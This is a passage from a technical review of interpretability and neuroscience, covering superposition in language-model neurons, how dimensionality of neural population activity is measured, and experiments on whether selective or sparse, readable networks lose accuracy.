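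testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related objection about the choice of text. One purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate behaviour that nobody expected, so the author wants to know which documents Goodfire used and whether its results hold for unusual ones. Suggestions include gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, tokens that cause strange behaviour, and prompts containing a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot. A neuron with one clear job in ordinary text might do something else in these cases. The text that Tigges and colleagues' agents wrote goes beyond existing examples, but its purpose was to activate known jobs more strongly, and so it is not a search for unknown ones.

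### Has anyone refuted superposition?

Together, the 2026 results weaken the claim that superposition is the main reason neurons in language models look mixed. If nearly every neuron in a layer had one job, that would be evidence against superposition in that layer. So far the evidence supports one job per neuron only for strong activations, and mainly in later layers.

The poor results for two-word phrases are what we would expect under superposition, since each phrase is rare and there are too many for each to have its own neuron. But the results are not conclusive, because a model might not represent every phrase as a feature, and a transcoder could learn to detect phrases simply because they are common patterns in its training text.

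Superposition could also be present in the residual stream but absent from the neurons, as Linsefors (2026) expects in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She argues that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, which would probably not be worth correcting. She also notes that when researchers split a model's MLP weights into simpler components, they found fewer active components than neurons.

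The dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B support her distinction. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, but the residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. If nearly every neuron has its own job, as Cammarata believes, and most of those jobs are different, then each layer writes far more than 4,096 meanings into the stream, and their directions must overlap. In that case, readable neurons would imply superposition in the residual stream.

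## How many dimensions neural activity uses

If a few directions in activity space capture almost all of a neural population's activity, researchers can plot it in two or three dimensions and may be able to interpret it, whatever the individual neurons respond to. No plot can show all of the activity when it spreads over thousands of directions, but a linear readout can then make more distinctions. Neuroscientists have reported both results, sometimes from the same data, because the number of dimensions they find depends on the experiment and on how they count them.

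### Counting dimensions

Researchers usually measure the dimensionality of neural activity with principal components analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation in order, each at right angles to the ones before. The variance along each direction is an eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues listed from largest to smallest form the spectrum. If two neurons always rise and fall together by the same amount, the first eigenvalue accounts for all the variance and the second is zero.

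In noisy recordings hardly any eigenvalue is exactly zero, so researchers need a rule for which ones to count. Some count the components needed to reach a certain share of the variance, such as 80%. Others use the participation ratio:

*D* = (Σᵢ *λ*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ *λ*ᵢ²

where *λ*ᵢ are the eigenvalues. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2, and three equal eigenvalues give 3.

In the colour-and-shape example, adding the conjunction neuron makes every labelling readable but raises the participation ratio only from 2 to about 2.1, because activity varies little along the extra direction.

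### Manifolds in the motor cortex

From the early 2000s, neuroscientists who recorded dozens or hundreds of neurons often found that a handful of components explained most of the activity. *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (Perich, 2026) recalls that this was surprising, given how complex brains are. Researchers call the surface on which the activity stays a neural manifold. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2018) reported that motor cortex activity during different movements shared a manifold.

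This does not hold for every region that controls movement. When two tasks each use 10 dimensions, the combined recordings will have 10 if the tasks share a manifold and 20 if their manifolds are at right angles. Using this logic, *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* reports that manifolds changed substantially between tasks in the premotor cortex, but not in the primary motor or somatosensory cortex.

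*Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a manifold limits what an animal can learn, rather than only reflecting the movements the animal happens to make. Two monkeys controlled a cursor through a computer that translated the activity of 85–91 units in the primary motor cortex into the cursor's velocity. Each day, the researchers found a ten-dimensional manifold that captured how the units normally varied together. They then changed the translation in one of two ways.

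In a simplified version, neurons 1 and 2 always rise and fall together, neuron 3 varies separately, and the cursor follows the sum of neurons 1 and 2. A change within the manifold might make the cursor follow neuron 3 instead. A change outside the manifold might make it follow the difference between neurons 1 and 2, which is normally zero, so the monkey would have to produce a new pattern of activity.

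The monkeys generally regained good control of the cursor in the 42 sessions with changes within the manifold, but learned little in the 54 sessions with changes outside it. When the researchers restored the original translation, performance dipped briefly after the changes within the manifold, another sign that the monkeys had learned them. The researchers ensured that both kinds of change were equally disruptive at first and required similar adjustments to single neurons' tuning.

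Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, conclude that such manifolds are not just a by-product of correlations. The experiment supports this well, because the manifold predicted what the monkeys could learn. Golub and colleagues later found that learning within the manifold did not change the patterns of activity, as Humphries (2020) describes in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*. The monkeys had apparently learned to use existing patterns for different movements.

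But these limits applied over hours, and Sadtler and colleagues thought that several days of practice might help with changes outside the manifold. They also did not claim that the motor cortex has ten dimensions. Their best estimate of the number varied from 4 to 16 between days, and a recording of 90 units can reveal at most 90 dimensions.

### What simple tasks can hide

Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli argued that an experiment's task also limits how many dimensions it can reveal. Neural activity usually changes smoothly, so similar moments and similar movements produce similar patterns. Suppose that a reach lasts 600 milliseconds and the pattern stays much the same for 200, which allows about three distinct patterns over time. If it also stays much the same across 90 degrees of reach direction, there are about four distinct patterns around the circle. The task can then produce only about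 3 × 4 = 12 dimensions, however many neurons the researchers record. (The numbers are illustrative.)

If the measured dimensionality is near this limit, researchers need a richer task rather than more electrodes. Perich notes that motor cortex activity has more dimensions across a broad range of movements than during simple reaching. In *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) found a related effect in rats. As they included more neurons, dimensionality rose faster between trials than while the rats were responding to a stimulus.

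The argument that one experiment can reveal only a limited number of dimensions weakens the case that brain activity is generally low-dimensional, but it does not show that more dimensions exist.

### The spectrum of the visual cortex

In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues used a much richer set of stimuli. They showed mice 2,800 natural images, each twice, while recording about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex. To remove noise, they found the principal components from one showing and counted only the variance that recurred in the other. The variance of the *n*th component was roughly proportional to 1/*n*. This pattern persisted when they removed the power-law spectrum of the images themselves.

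A 1/*n* spectrum has no natural cut-off, so different ways of counting give very different answers. For an exact 1/*n* spectrum with 10,000 components, they are:

| Way of counting | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 58 |
| Components needed for 50% of the variance | 75 |
| Components needed for 80% of the variance | about 1,400 |
| Components needed for 90% of the variance | about 3,800 |

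Stringer and colleagues explained the spectrum as a compromise between carrying information and responding smoothly. A flat spectrum would carry the most information, but tiny changes in an image could then change the response drastically. They proved that the code can be smooth only if the variance falls fast enough from each dimension to the next.

The simplest case is a striped pattern that varies only in angle. A neuron's tuning curve is a sum of waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on over the full range of angles. When the angle changes slightly, the wave that repeats *k* times moves *k* times as far through its cycle as the wave that repeats once, so it adds *k*² times its variance to the squared change in the response. If the variance falls as 1/*k*^*α*, the total is proportional to Σ *k*^(2 − *α*), which is finite only if *α* is greater than 3. For stimuli that vary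 in *d* ways, *α* must be greater than 1 + 2/*d*. Natural images vary in very many ways, so their limit is close to 1, about where the mouse data seemed to lie. The researchers also confirmed that simpler sets of stimuli produced steeper spectra.

Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, found that this way of removing noise is biased. Noise tilts the estimated directions away from the true ones, which makes the spectrum look flatter than it is. With a different estimator, two power laws fit the spectrum of the same recordings better than one, and the later part had an exponent of about 1.2. Raising the exponent from 1 to 1.2 across a whole spectrum of 10,000 components would cut the share of variance in the weaker dimensions, those beyond the hundredth, from 47% to 25%.

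The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes the code as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work suggested. It also reports that models of the visual cortex predicted activity along the main directions across the population over 25% better than they predicted the activity of single neurons.

*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in monkeys too. But that analysis used data from only 166 neurons and relied on the method that Pospisil and Pillow found to be biased.

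### From people's brains to a million neurons

In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) looked for a similar spectrum in people. They used brain scans of volunteers who had each seen about 10,000 natural scenes, and counted only variation that recurred when the same person saw an image again. The spectrum was consistent with a power law over almost four orders of magnitude, so any estimate of the number of dimensions would depend on the amount of data. They call such a code scale-free. They could not rule out other long-tailed distributions. Each measurement from a scan averages over many neurons, but they found a similar pattern in electrode recordings from monkeys.

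Many of the dimensions were also shared between people. When the researchers aligned the brains by anatomy alone, they could match only about the first ten. When they also allowed a rotation of each person's activity, the match extended over about two orders of magnitude. Anatomical alignment can fail even if every small piece of tissue has a counterpart in the other brain, because the counterpart may be in a different place. The improvement from rotation therefore doesn't show that the original axes are arbitrary.

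Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, recorded up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex during spontaneous behaviour. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to behaviour, but the number of reliable dimensions kept growing as the researchers included more neurons. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, over 90% of the dimensions had no connection to the animals' movements or sensory input. Alipasha Vaziri, who leads the laboratory, suggests that they may reflect internal states such as hunger. These dimensions are reliable, but nobody yet knows whether the brain uses them.

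Another study seems to contradict this finding. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* reports that dimensionality grows more slowly than the number of neurons, but it uses the participation ratio. For *N* neurons with equal variance and an average squared correlation of *c*, the participation ratio is

*D* = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*c*]

If *c* is 0.01, which corresponds to typical correlations of about 0.1, then 100 neurons give about 50 dimensions and 10,000 give 99, and no number of neurons can give more than 100. A population can therefore keep gaining weak but reliable dimensions while its participation ratio hardly changes.

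### A summary or a mechanism?

Humphries separates two claims researchers might make when they reduce the activity of thousands of neurons to a few dimensions. The "weak principle" is that dimension reduction is a convenient way to make sense of the data. The "strong principle" is that it reveals the signals the brain computes with. If the strong principle is right, a neuron that fires before a mouse turns left may have no meaning of its own, because it only contributes to the population's pattern for turning left.

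He shows how the same recording can seem to support either principle. In another experiment by Stringer and colleagues, 128 components explained about 86% of the variance that roughly 10,000 mouse neurons shared during spontaneous behaviour. That is many components to interpret, but only about 1% of the possible number. The count also depends on the length of the time steps used. If one neuron always fires ten milliseconds after another, the two look unrelated in one-millisecond steps but closely correlated in half-second steps. Longer steps therefore tend to give fewer dimensions, and this recording used half-second steps.

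Several findings support the strong principle. Many circuits keep working after losing a few neurons, and some neurons in a leech take part in both swimming and crawling. Humphries also cites Sadtler and colleagues' experiment, which is more direct evidence because it changed the neural activity the monkeys had to produce.

Humphries argues against the strong principle by pointing out that simulated networks can produce low-dimensional activity without the many cell types found in the cortex, or the complex calculations that a single neuron's dendrites can perform. If low-dimensional signals were all that mattered, it would be unclear why brains have either. Sparse coding also counts against the principle, because if each neuron responds to its own rare feature, few neurons vary together and the population has many dimensions. Humphries suggests that both principles apply in the brain.

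Sparse coding also shows why a high dimension count is not evidence of mixed selectivity. If a thousand purely selective neurons each detect a different, independent feature, their activity occupies a thousand dimensions.

### Flat and curved dimensions

PCA counts only linear dimensions, those of the smallest flat space that contains the activity. Activity that lies on a curved surface can have a much lower intrinsic dimensionality, which is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on that surface. Perich compares this to a sheet of paper folded into a crane. The sheet is still a two-dimensional surface even though the crane takes up three dimensions.

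Suppose a population of neurons tracks which way an animal's head is pointing. Its activity forms a loop, which has one intrinsic dimension. If every neuron's tuning is a cosine curve, the loop is flat and has two linear dimensions, however many neurons there are. A linear readout can pick out only one continuous range of headings. If each neuron instead responds to a narrow range, the loop bends through many linear dimensions, and a linear readout can respond to north and south but not to east or west. The intrinsic dimensionality is therefore the number of variables the population tracks, while the linear dimensionality affects how freely a downstream neuron can use them.

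Grid cells in rats show how linear and intrinsic dimensionality can differ. Perich describes recordings of more than a hundred cells whose activity lay mostly within six linear dimensions. Within that space, the activity formed the surface of a doughnut, which has two intrinsic dimensions, like the floor the rats moved on. Humphries notes that linear methods can only set an upper limit on intrinsic dimensionality, so the long spectra from the visual cortex do not rule out a simpler curved structure. Gauthaman and colleagues accept this.

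Perich thinks there is probably no real disagreement, because activity can be high-dimensional in one sense and low-dimensional in another. This distinction explains the grid cell findings, but not the dispute over mouse visual cortex. Pospisil and Pillow disagree with Stringer and colleagues about the same linear spectrum in the same recordings, so at most one of the two estimates can be right.

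### Compression towards higher areas

Many neuroscientists expect the brain to discard dimensions as it turns sensory detail into decisions. In 2018 Scott Brincat, Earl Miller and colleagues reported that dimensionality fell progressively from sensory to frontal areas in monkeys performing a categorisation task. According to Medical Xpress' *As brain extracts meaning from vision, study tracks progression of processing* (2018), prefrontal neurons focused largely on one dimension. Rigotti and colleagues' experiment, which Miller also worked on, had found high-dimensional activity in the same region. The article suggests that prefrontal neurons use as many dimensions as the current goal requires. This fits the tasks, since Rigotti and colleagues' monkeys had to remember combinations of pictures and their order.

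In *Categorization is ‘baked’ into the brain* (2026), Barrett and Miller made a broader case based partly on anatomy. The primary sensory areas contain many small, sparsely connected pyramidal neurons, the cortex's main type of excitatory cell. Towards the limbic areas, which help to regulate the body, these neurons become fewer, larger and more densely connected. Barrett and Miller argue that signals lose detail as they travel in this direction, and that signals travelling back expand compact predictions into detailed ones, which shape how the brain processes incoming information.

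This is suggestive, but the number of neurons in an area sets only an upper limit on dimensionality, and that limit is very high even in an area with relatively few cells. The direct measurements also disagree. Gauthaman and colleagues found similar spectra in four successive areas of the human visual cortex, with only a slight change in slope. In mice, Posani and colleagues found that the participation ratio rose towards cognitive areas.

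Chorghay, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Why all roads don't lead to Rome*, found scale-free spectra in most of the human visual areas they studied, but not in certain higher ones. Artificial networks trained without a specific task also had such spectra, but lost them when fine-tuned for one. They conclude that the geometry depends on a system's computational goal. That explanation fits the conflicting results better than a general rule of compression does. A stronger test would measure the same areas in the same animals during both a simple task and a rich one.

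### Illusions from dimension reduction

Dimension reduction can make activity look simpler than it is. In the colour-and-shape population with the conjunction neuron, the first two principal components account for 94% of the variance. A researcher who kept only those two would miss the dimension that lets a linear readout detect "exactly one". Humphries similarly warns that discarding weak components as noise tends to remove neurons that vary independently of the rest. Modelling work suggests that in the visual cortex these neurons may respond most consistently to a stimulus.

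PCA can also find patterns when neurons share no signal. Suppose the activity of each of several thousand neurons drifts at random, taking a small step up or down at every moment, independently of the others. Over a long recording, the eigenvalues fall roughly as 1/*n*². The first component then explains about 61% of the variance, the first two explain 76%, and the participation ratio is about 2.5. The components look like smooth waves, and plotting the first against the second gives a neat curve, even though no neuron has a rhythm and the neurons have only their slow drift in common. A low dimension count therefore means little until researchers have compared it with equally smooth data that have no shared signal.

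A low-dimensional summary of neural activity may be accurate only under the conditions that produced it. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, describes evidence that a low-dimensional version of an artificial network's activity can account well for the network's behaviour on its training data yet fail on data of a different kind. In a brain, the equivalent would be a manifold that explains reaching for targets but not climbing a tree.

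## Whether readable neurons cost ability

If networks are capable because their neurons mix many variables, making the neurons readable should make the networks worse. The evidence from brains, such as the loss of nonlinear mixing when monkeys made mistakes, is only correlational. In an artificial network, researchers can delete readable neurons, or train the network to have more or fewer of them, and measure the effect on accuracy.

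### Deleting neurons

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues compared image classifiers that had learned general rules with classifiers that had memorised their training images. To force memorisation, they shuffled some of the labels, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "ship". They then set more and more neurons to zero, in random order, and measured accuracy on the training images.

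The memorising networks failed after fewer deletions. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on correct labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood deletions better than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that memorising unrelated examples takes up more of a network's capacity, so a deletion is more likely to destroy something the network uses. But the memorising networks also coped worse with random noise added to all their neurons. Their fragility was therefore not specific to the neurons' axes, so it is weak evidence on whether readable neurons are harmful.

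A second experiment addressed readable neurons more directly. For each neuron, the researchers calculated a class selectivity index:

*S* = (*μ*_max − *μ*_rest) / (*μ*_max + *μ*_rest)

Here *μ*_max is the neuron's average activity for the class that activates it most, and *μ*_rest is its average for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Deleting highly selective neurons did no more damage than deleting unselective ones. In the network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, deleting the more selective neurons did less damage (correlation −0.43), mainly because of the early layers.

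Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy doesn't show the full effect of deleting a neuron. In one layer, deleting a single neuron could cut accuracy on one class by as much as 50%, and more than half of the neurons caused a drop of over 10% on some class. With 1,000 classes, losing 50 percentage points on one of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points. The figures probably exaggerate how specialised the neurons are, because they use the worst-affected class for each neuron and the ImageNet test had only 50 images per class. Even so, deleting a neuron can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average.

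### Training for and against selectivity

Deletion cannot show whether a network needed selective neurons in order to learn. It can also miss an essential job if several neurons do it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed what the networks learned, by adding a term to the training loss:

loss = classification error − *α* × (average class selectivity)

The classification error is the usual cross-entropy. Selectivity is averaged over the neurons in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer. Training minimises the loss, so a positive *α* rewards selective neurons and a negative *α* penalises them. The researchers trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

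| Network and images | Change in class selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced from 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced from 0.35 to 0.12 | No reliable change |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Increased, with *α* = 5 | Fell to about 25% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 2.5-fold | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20-fold | Fell by about 2% |
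| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 10-fold | Fell by about 1% |

ResNet18 learned more class selectivity than it needed. Rewarding further selectivity lowered its accuracy, even at the weakest setting.

A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its code, as when the colour and shape neurons become neurons A and B, without losing any selective directions. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest selectivity. The highest selectivity they found also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks were not mainly rotating their codes. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, where the networks may have moved some selectivity into other directions.

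Selective neurons may still help a network learn. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked a larger network, ResNet-50, over 90 passes through the ImageNet training images. Class selectivity rose sharply during the first pass, then fell in the early and middle layers. A strong penalty on selectivity in those layers from the start of training reduced accuracy for as long as it lasted, but the same penalty made little difference if it began after the first pass. Weak penalties did little harm at any time, which fits Leavitt and Morcos's results. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons provide crude shortcuts while the network is still behaving almost linearly, but they have not established why the shortcuts matter later.

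### Selective is not the same as readable

Class selectivity is a poor measure of readability. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a neuron that detects fur might fire equally for cats, dogs, deer and horses and not at all for other classes. Its average response to the nine classes other than its top one is 3/9 of its maximum, so its selectivity index is 0.5. A polysemantic neuron that fires equally for cats and cars averages 1/9 of its maximum on the other nine classes and scores 0.8. A perfectly readable edge detector that responds equally to every class scores 0. Penalising this index can therefore remove a polysemantic neuron and keep a readable one.

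Rewarding the index also pushes early layers to classify an image before the network has detected its parts. This cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy, because Leavitt and Morcos saw a similar pattern when they applied the extra term only to the last three layers. But it is a reason to expect class-selective neurons to reduce accuracy in a way that readable neurons in general would not. Morcos and colleagues warned that they had not measured selectivity for features. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Ukita in which deleting neurons with strong preferences for the angle of an edge did more damage than deleting neurons with weak preferences.

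A fairer test would compare readable and unreadable neurons in networks of the same size with the same training data. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 comes close, since the model was no larger and he judged nearly all of its last-layer neurons readable. In language models, Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual activation function with a "softmax linear unit", which makes the neurons in a layer compete. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that this raised the share of neurons that respond to a single recognisable concept without making the models worse. However, Elhage and colleagues suspected that it made some features readable by hiding others more deeply.

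### Networks with few connections

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more drastic change in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the connection weights to be zero. A neuron with only a few connections cannot easily take part in many different computations.

After every training step, the program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first and fewer as training went on, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The models also had a milder limit on activations, about one in four of which could be nonzero.

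The researchers then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. They gave every node an on-off switch. A node could be a neuron, a channel in an attention head (which moves information between tokens), or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.
2. Switching a node off fixed its activity at its average over the training text.
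3. A program adjusted the switches to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of nodes left on.
4. The researchers compared the smallest circuits that reached a given loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections, at any given loss, as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark and another signalled its type. An attention head then found the mark and copied its type to the end of the text.

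Another circuit chose between one and two closing brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and that a stray bracket in an earlier comment would make it close too many. The model made both mistakes. This is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit is, because the researchers used the explanation to predict mistakes they had not yet seen.

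When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits simpler but the model worse. When they instead fixed the number of nonzero weights and made the model larger, it predicted code better and its circuits became simpler. Readability therefore did not impose a fixed limit on ability, but the researchers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, for both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. Some of the extra computing is needed because hardware is built for dense calculations and because some neurons stop working during training, so better methods could reduce it. The researchers do not expect this kind of sparse model ever to match dense ones in efficiency, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

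The researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translated activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other type. A second edit, to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents this approach as one of two ways forward, the other being more efficient methods of training readable models, and acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models remain unexplained.

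### Are the small circuits real?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But several tests suggested that the circuits did not show what the models were doing.

One test used a nonsensical task in which the circuit had to follow text such as "when Rita went to the woods," with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The pruning program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

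Suppose three nodes contribute +3, −2 and −1 to the score for an answer. The total is zero, so the full model is neutral. If the program switches off the two negative nodes, the remaining circuit strongly favours an answer that the full model would not give.

Other nodes had different functions in the pruned circuit and the original model. One detected questions in the circuit but did not distinguish them from statements in the original model. Drori also ran the pruning program 100 times on sentences such as "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged him", always with two people of different genders. A circuit can choose the right pronoun for these sentences by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The original model was right 81% of the time on sentences with two people of the same gender, so it could not have relied on the opposite-gender rule.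 Yet many of the 77 circuits that reached the required loss got nearly all of these same-gender sentences wrong.

Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activity. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought that averaging might have been more faithful. One commenter found the examples of nodes changing jobs very clear but was surprised that zeroing gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite. Another had seen similar problems in related work and suspected that they might also affect recent studies of neurons, but had not checked. That commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the unselected nodes to delete, so that a circuit would have to work even when the effects of the deletions did not happen to cancel in its favour.

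The objection applies less to the neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found, because they ranked neurons by estimated effect rather than searching for a set of deletions that gave the right answer. As Drori says, it applies to the pruning method, not to training with sparse weights. But the sixteenfold difference depends on that method, so the comparison needs repeating with a better one. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because predictions based on it held for the unpruned model.

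Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied one weight at a time instead of pruning. They removed a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%, and the rule covered no more than half the text.

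On text not used to write the rules, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed, as did 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. This supports the claim that sparse training makes a network more readable, although most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so some weights that failed may have a simple meaning that the rules could not express. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

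Making a network sparse after training may not simplify its circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from a trained vision model. The remaining weights formed clearer modules, but the circuits for recognising each class grew slightly, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of the model's nodes. The model differed from Gao and colleagues' in many other ways, including being far less sparse, so this is only weak evidence that sparsity has to be imposed during training.

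### Do disentangled codes help?

Advocates of factorised codes expect readability to improve ability rather than reduce it. If each variable has its own unit, a network should need fewer examples to learn a later task and should recombine familiar values easily.

van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, tested the first prediction with puzzles like those in intelligence tests, in which one has to infer a rule from a grid of pictures and choose the missing one. They took the codes learned by 360 unsupervised models and trained 3,600 further networks to solve puzzles from them. The networks learned faster, and from fewer examples, when the codes were more disentangled. Locatello and colleagues, who had earlier found no clear sign of such a benefit, repeated the experiment in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement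 Without Compromises* (2020) and found that better codes helped only when training examples were scarce. The evidence is also correlational, since models with more disentangled codes may differ in other ways.

The second prediction seems almost true by definition. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) explains that a truly disentangled model should easily handle new combinations of familiar feature values, because it can treat each feature separately. Such a model, having seen red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, would recognise a red triangle as red and as a triangle.

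In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, including Jeffrey Bowers, who defends localist models, tested whether disentangled codes help networks handle new combinations of familiar features. They trained variational autoencoders on pictures of simple shapes, left out certain combinations of features, and then checked whether the networks could reconstruct them. The networks managed only the easy cases, however disentangled their codes were. Giving the decoder a perfectly disentangled code did not solve the problem. In a 2022 follow-up, they found that when a network failed, its encoder had also mapped the new combinations to the wrong place in the latent space.

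The two arguments are compatible. Researchers score disentanglement on combinations like those in training, and a network trained on three of the four combinations of two colours and two shapes can have separate units for colour and shape on those three but still represent the fourth incorrectly. The decoder also has difficulty when features interact, because it cannot work out how a shape looks in a new position by adding a picture of the shape to a picture of the position. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the link between disentanglement and new combinations as still unclear, and identifies interacting features as the hard case. Its method adds explicit bindings between roles and fillers, as in Smolensky's tensor products, so that the network has both separate parts and operations for recombining them.

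### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that, for many important decisions, readable models don't have to be less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she recommends using models that are interpretable in themselves, rather than building an unreadable model and then a second one to explain it. If the explanation always agreed with the model, it could replace the model, so a useful black box must sometimes behave differently from its explanation.

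Her claim about accuracy concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age, blood pressure or number of previous arrests. She argues that simple methods usually perform about as well as complex ones on such data once researchers have prepared the features carefully. One of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences, predicted rearrest in Florida data about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used.

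Rudin also argues more generally that a limited set of data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. This makes it reasonable to look for a readable model, but does not guarantee that one exists. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), she and David Carlson complain that most people never try to find one. They contrast decisions in which a single error may be too many with the tasks for which the field mainly developed its methods, such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements.

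Breiman's hepatitis data are the kind Rudin has in mind, yet his random forest made fewer errors on them than logistic regression did. But the difference was only about eight patients, and logistic regression is just one of many readable methods. The result does show that the first simple model someone tries may not be good enough.

Rudin's evidence does not apply easily to photographs or text. Unlike a patient's age, the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing on its own, so a model of images has to learn its features. A short list of rules over pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. Rudin does describe interpretable image classifiers, including one that compares parts of a bird with parts of birds from its training images. These comparisons can explain a decision in terms that people understand, but the network that measures their similarity still uses learned features that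 may be hard to read.
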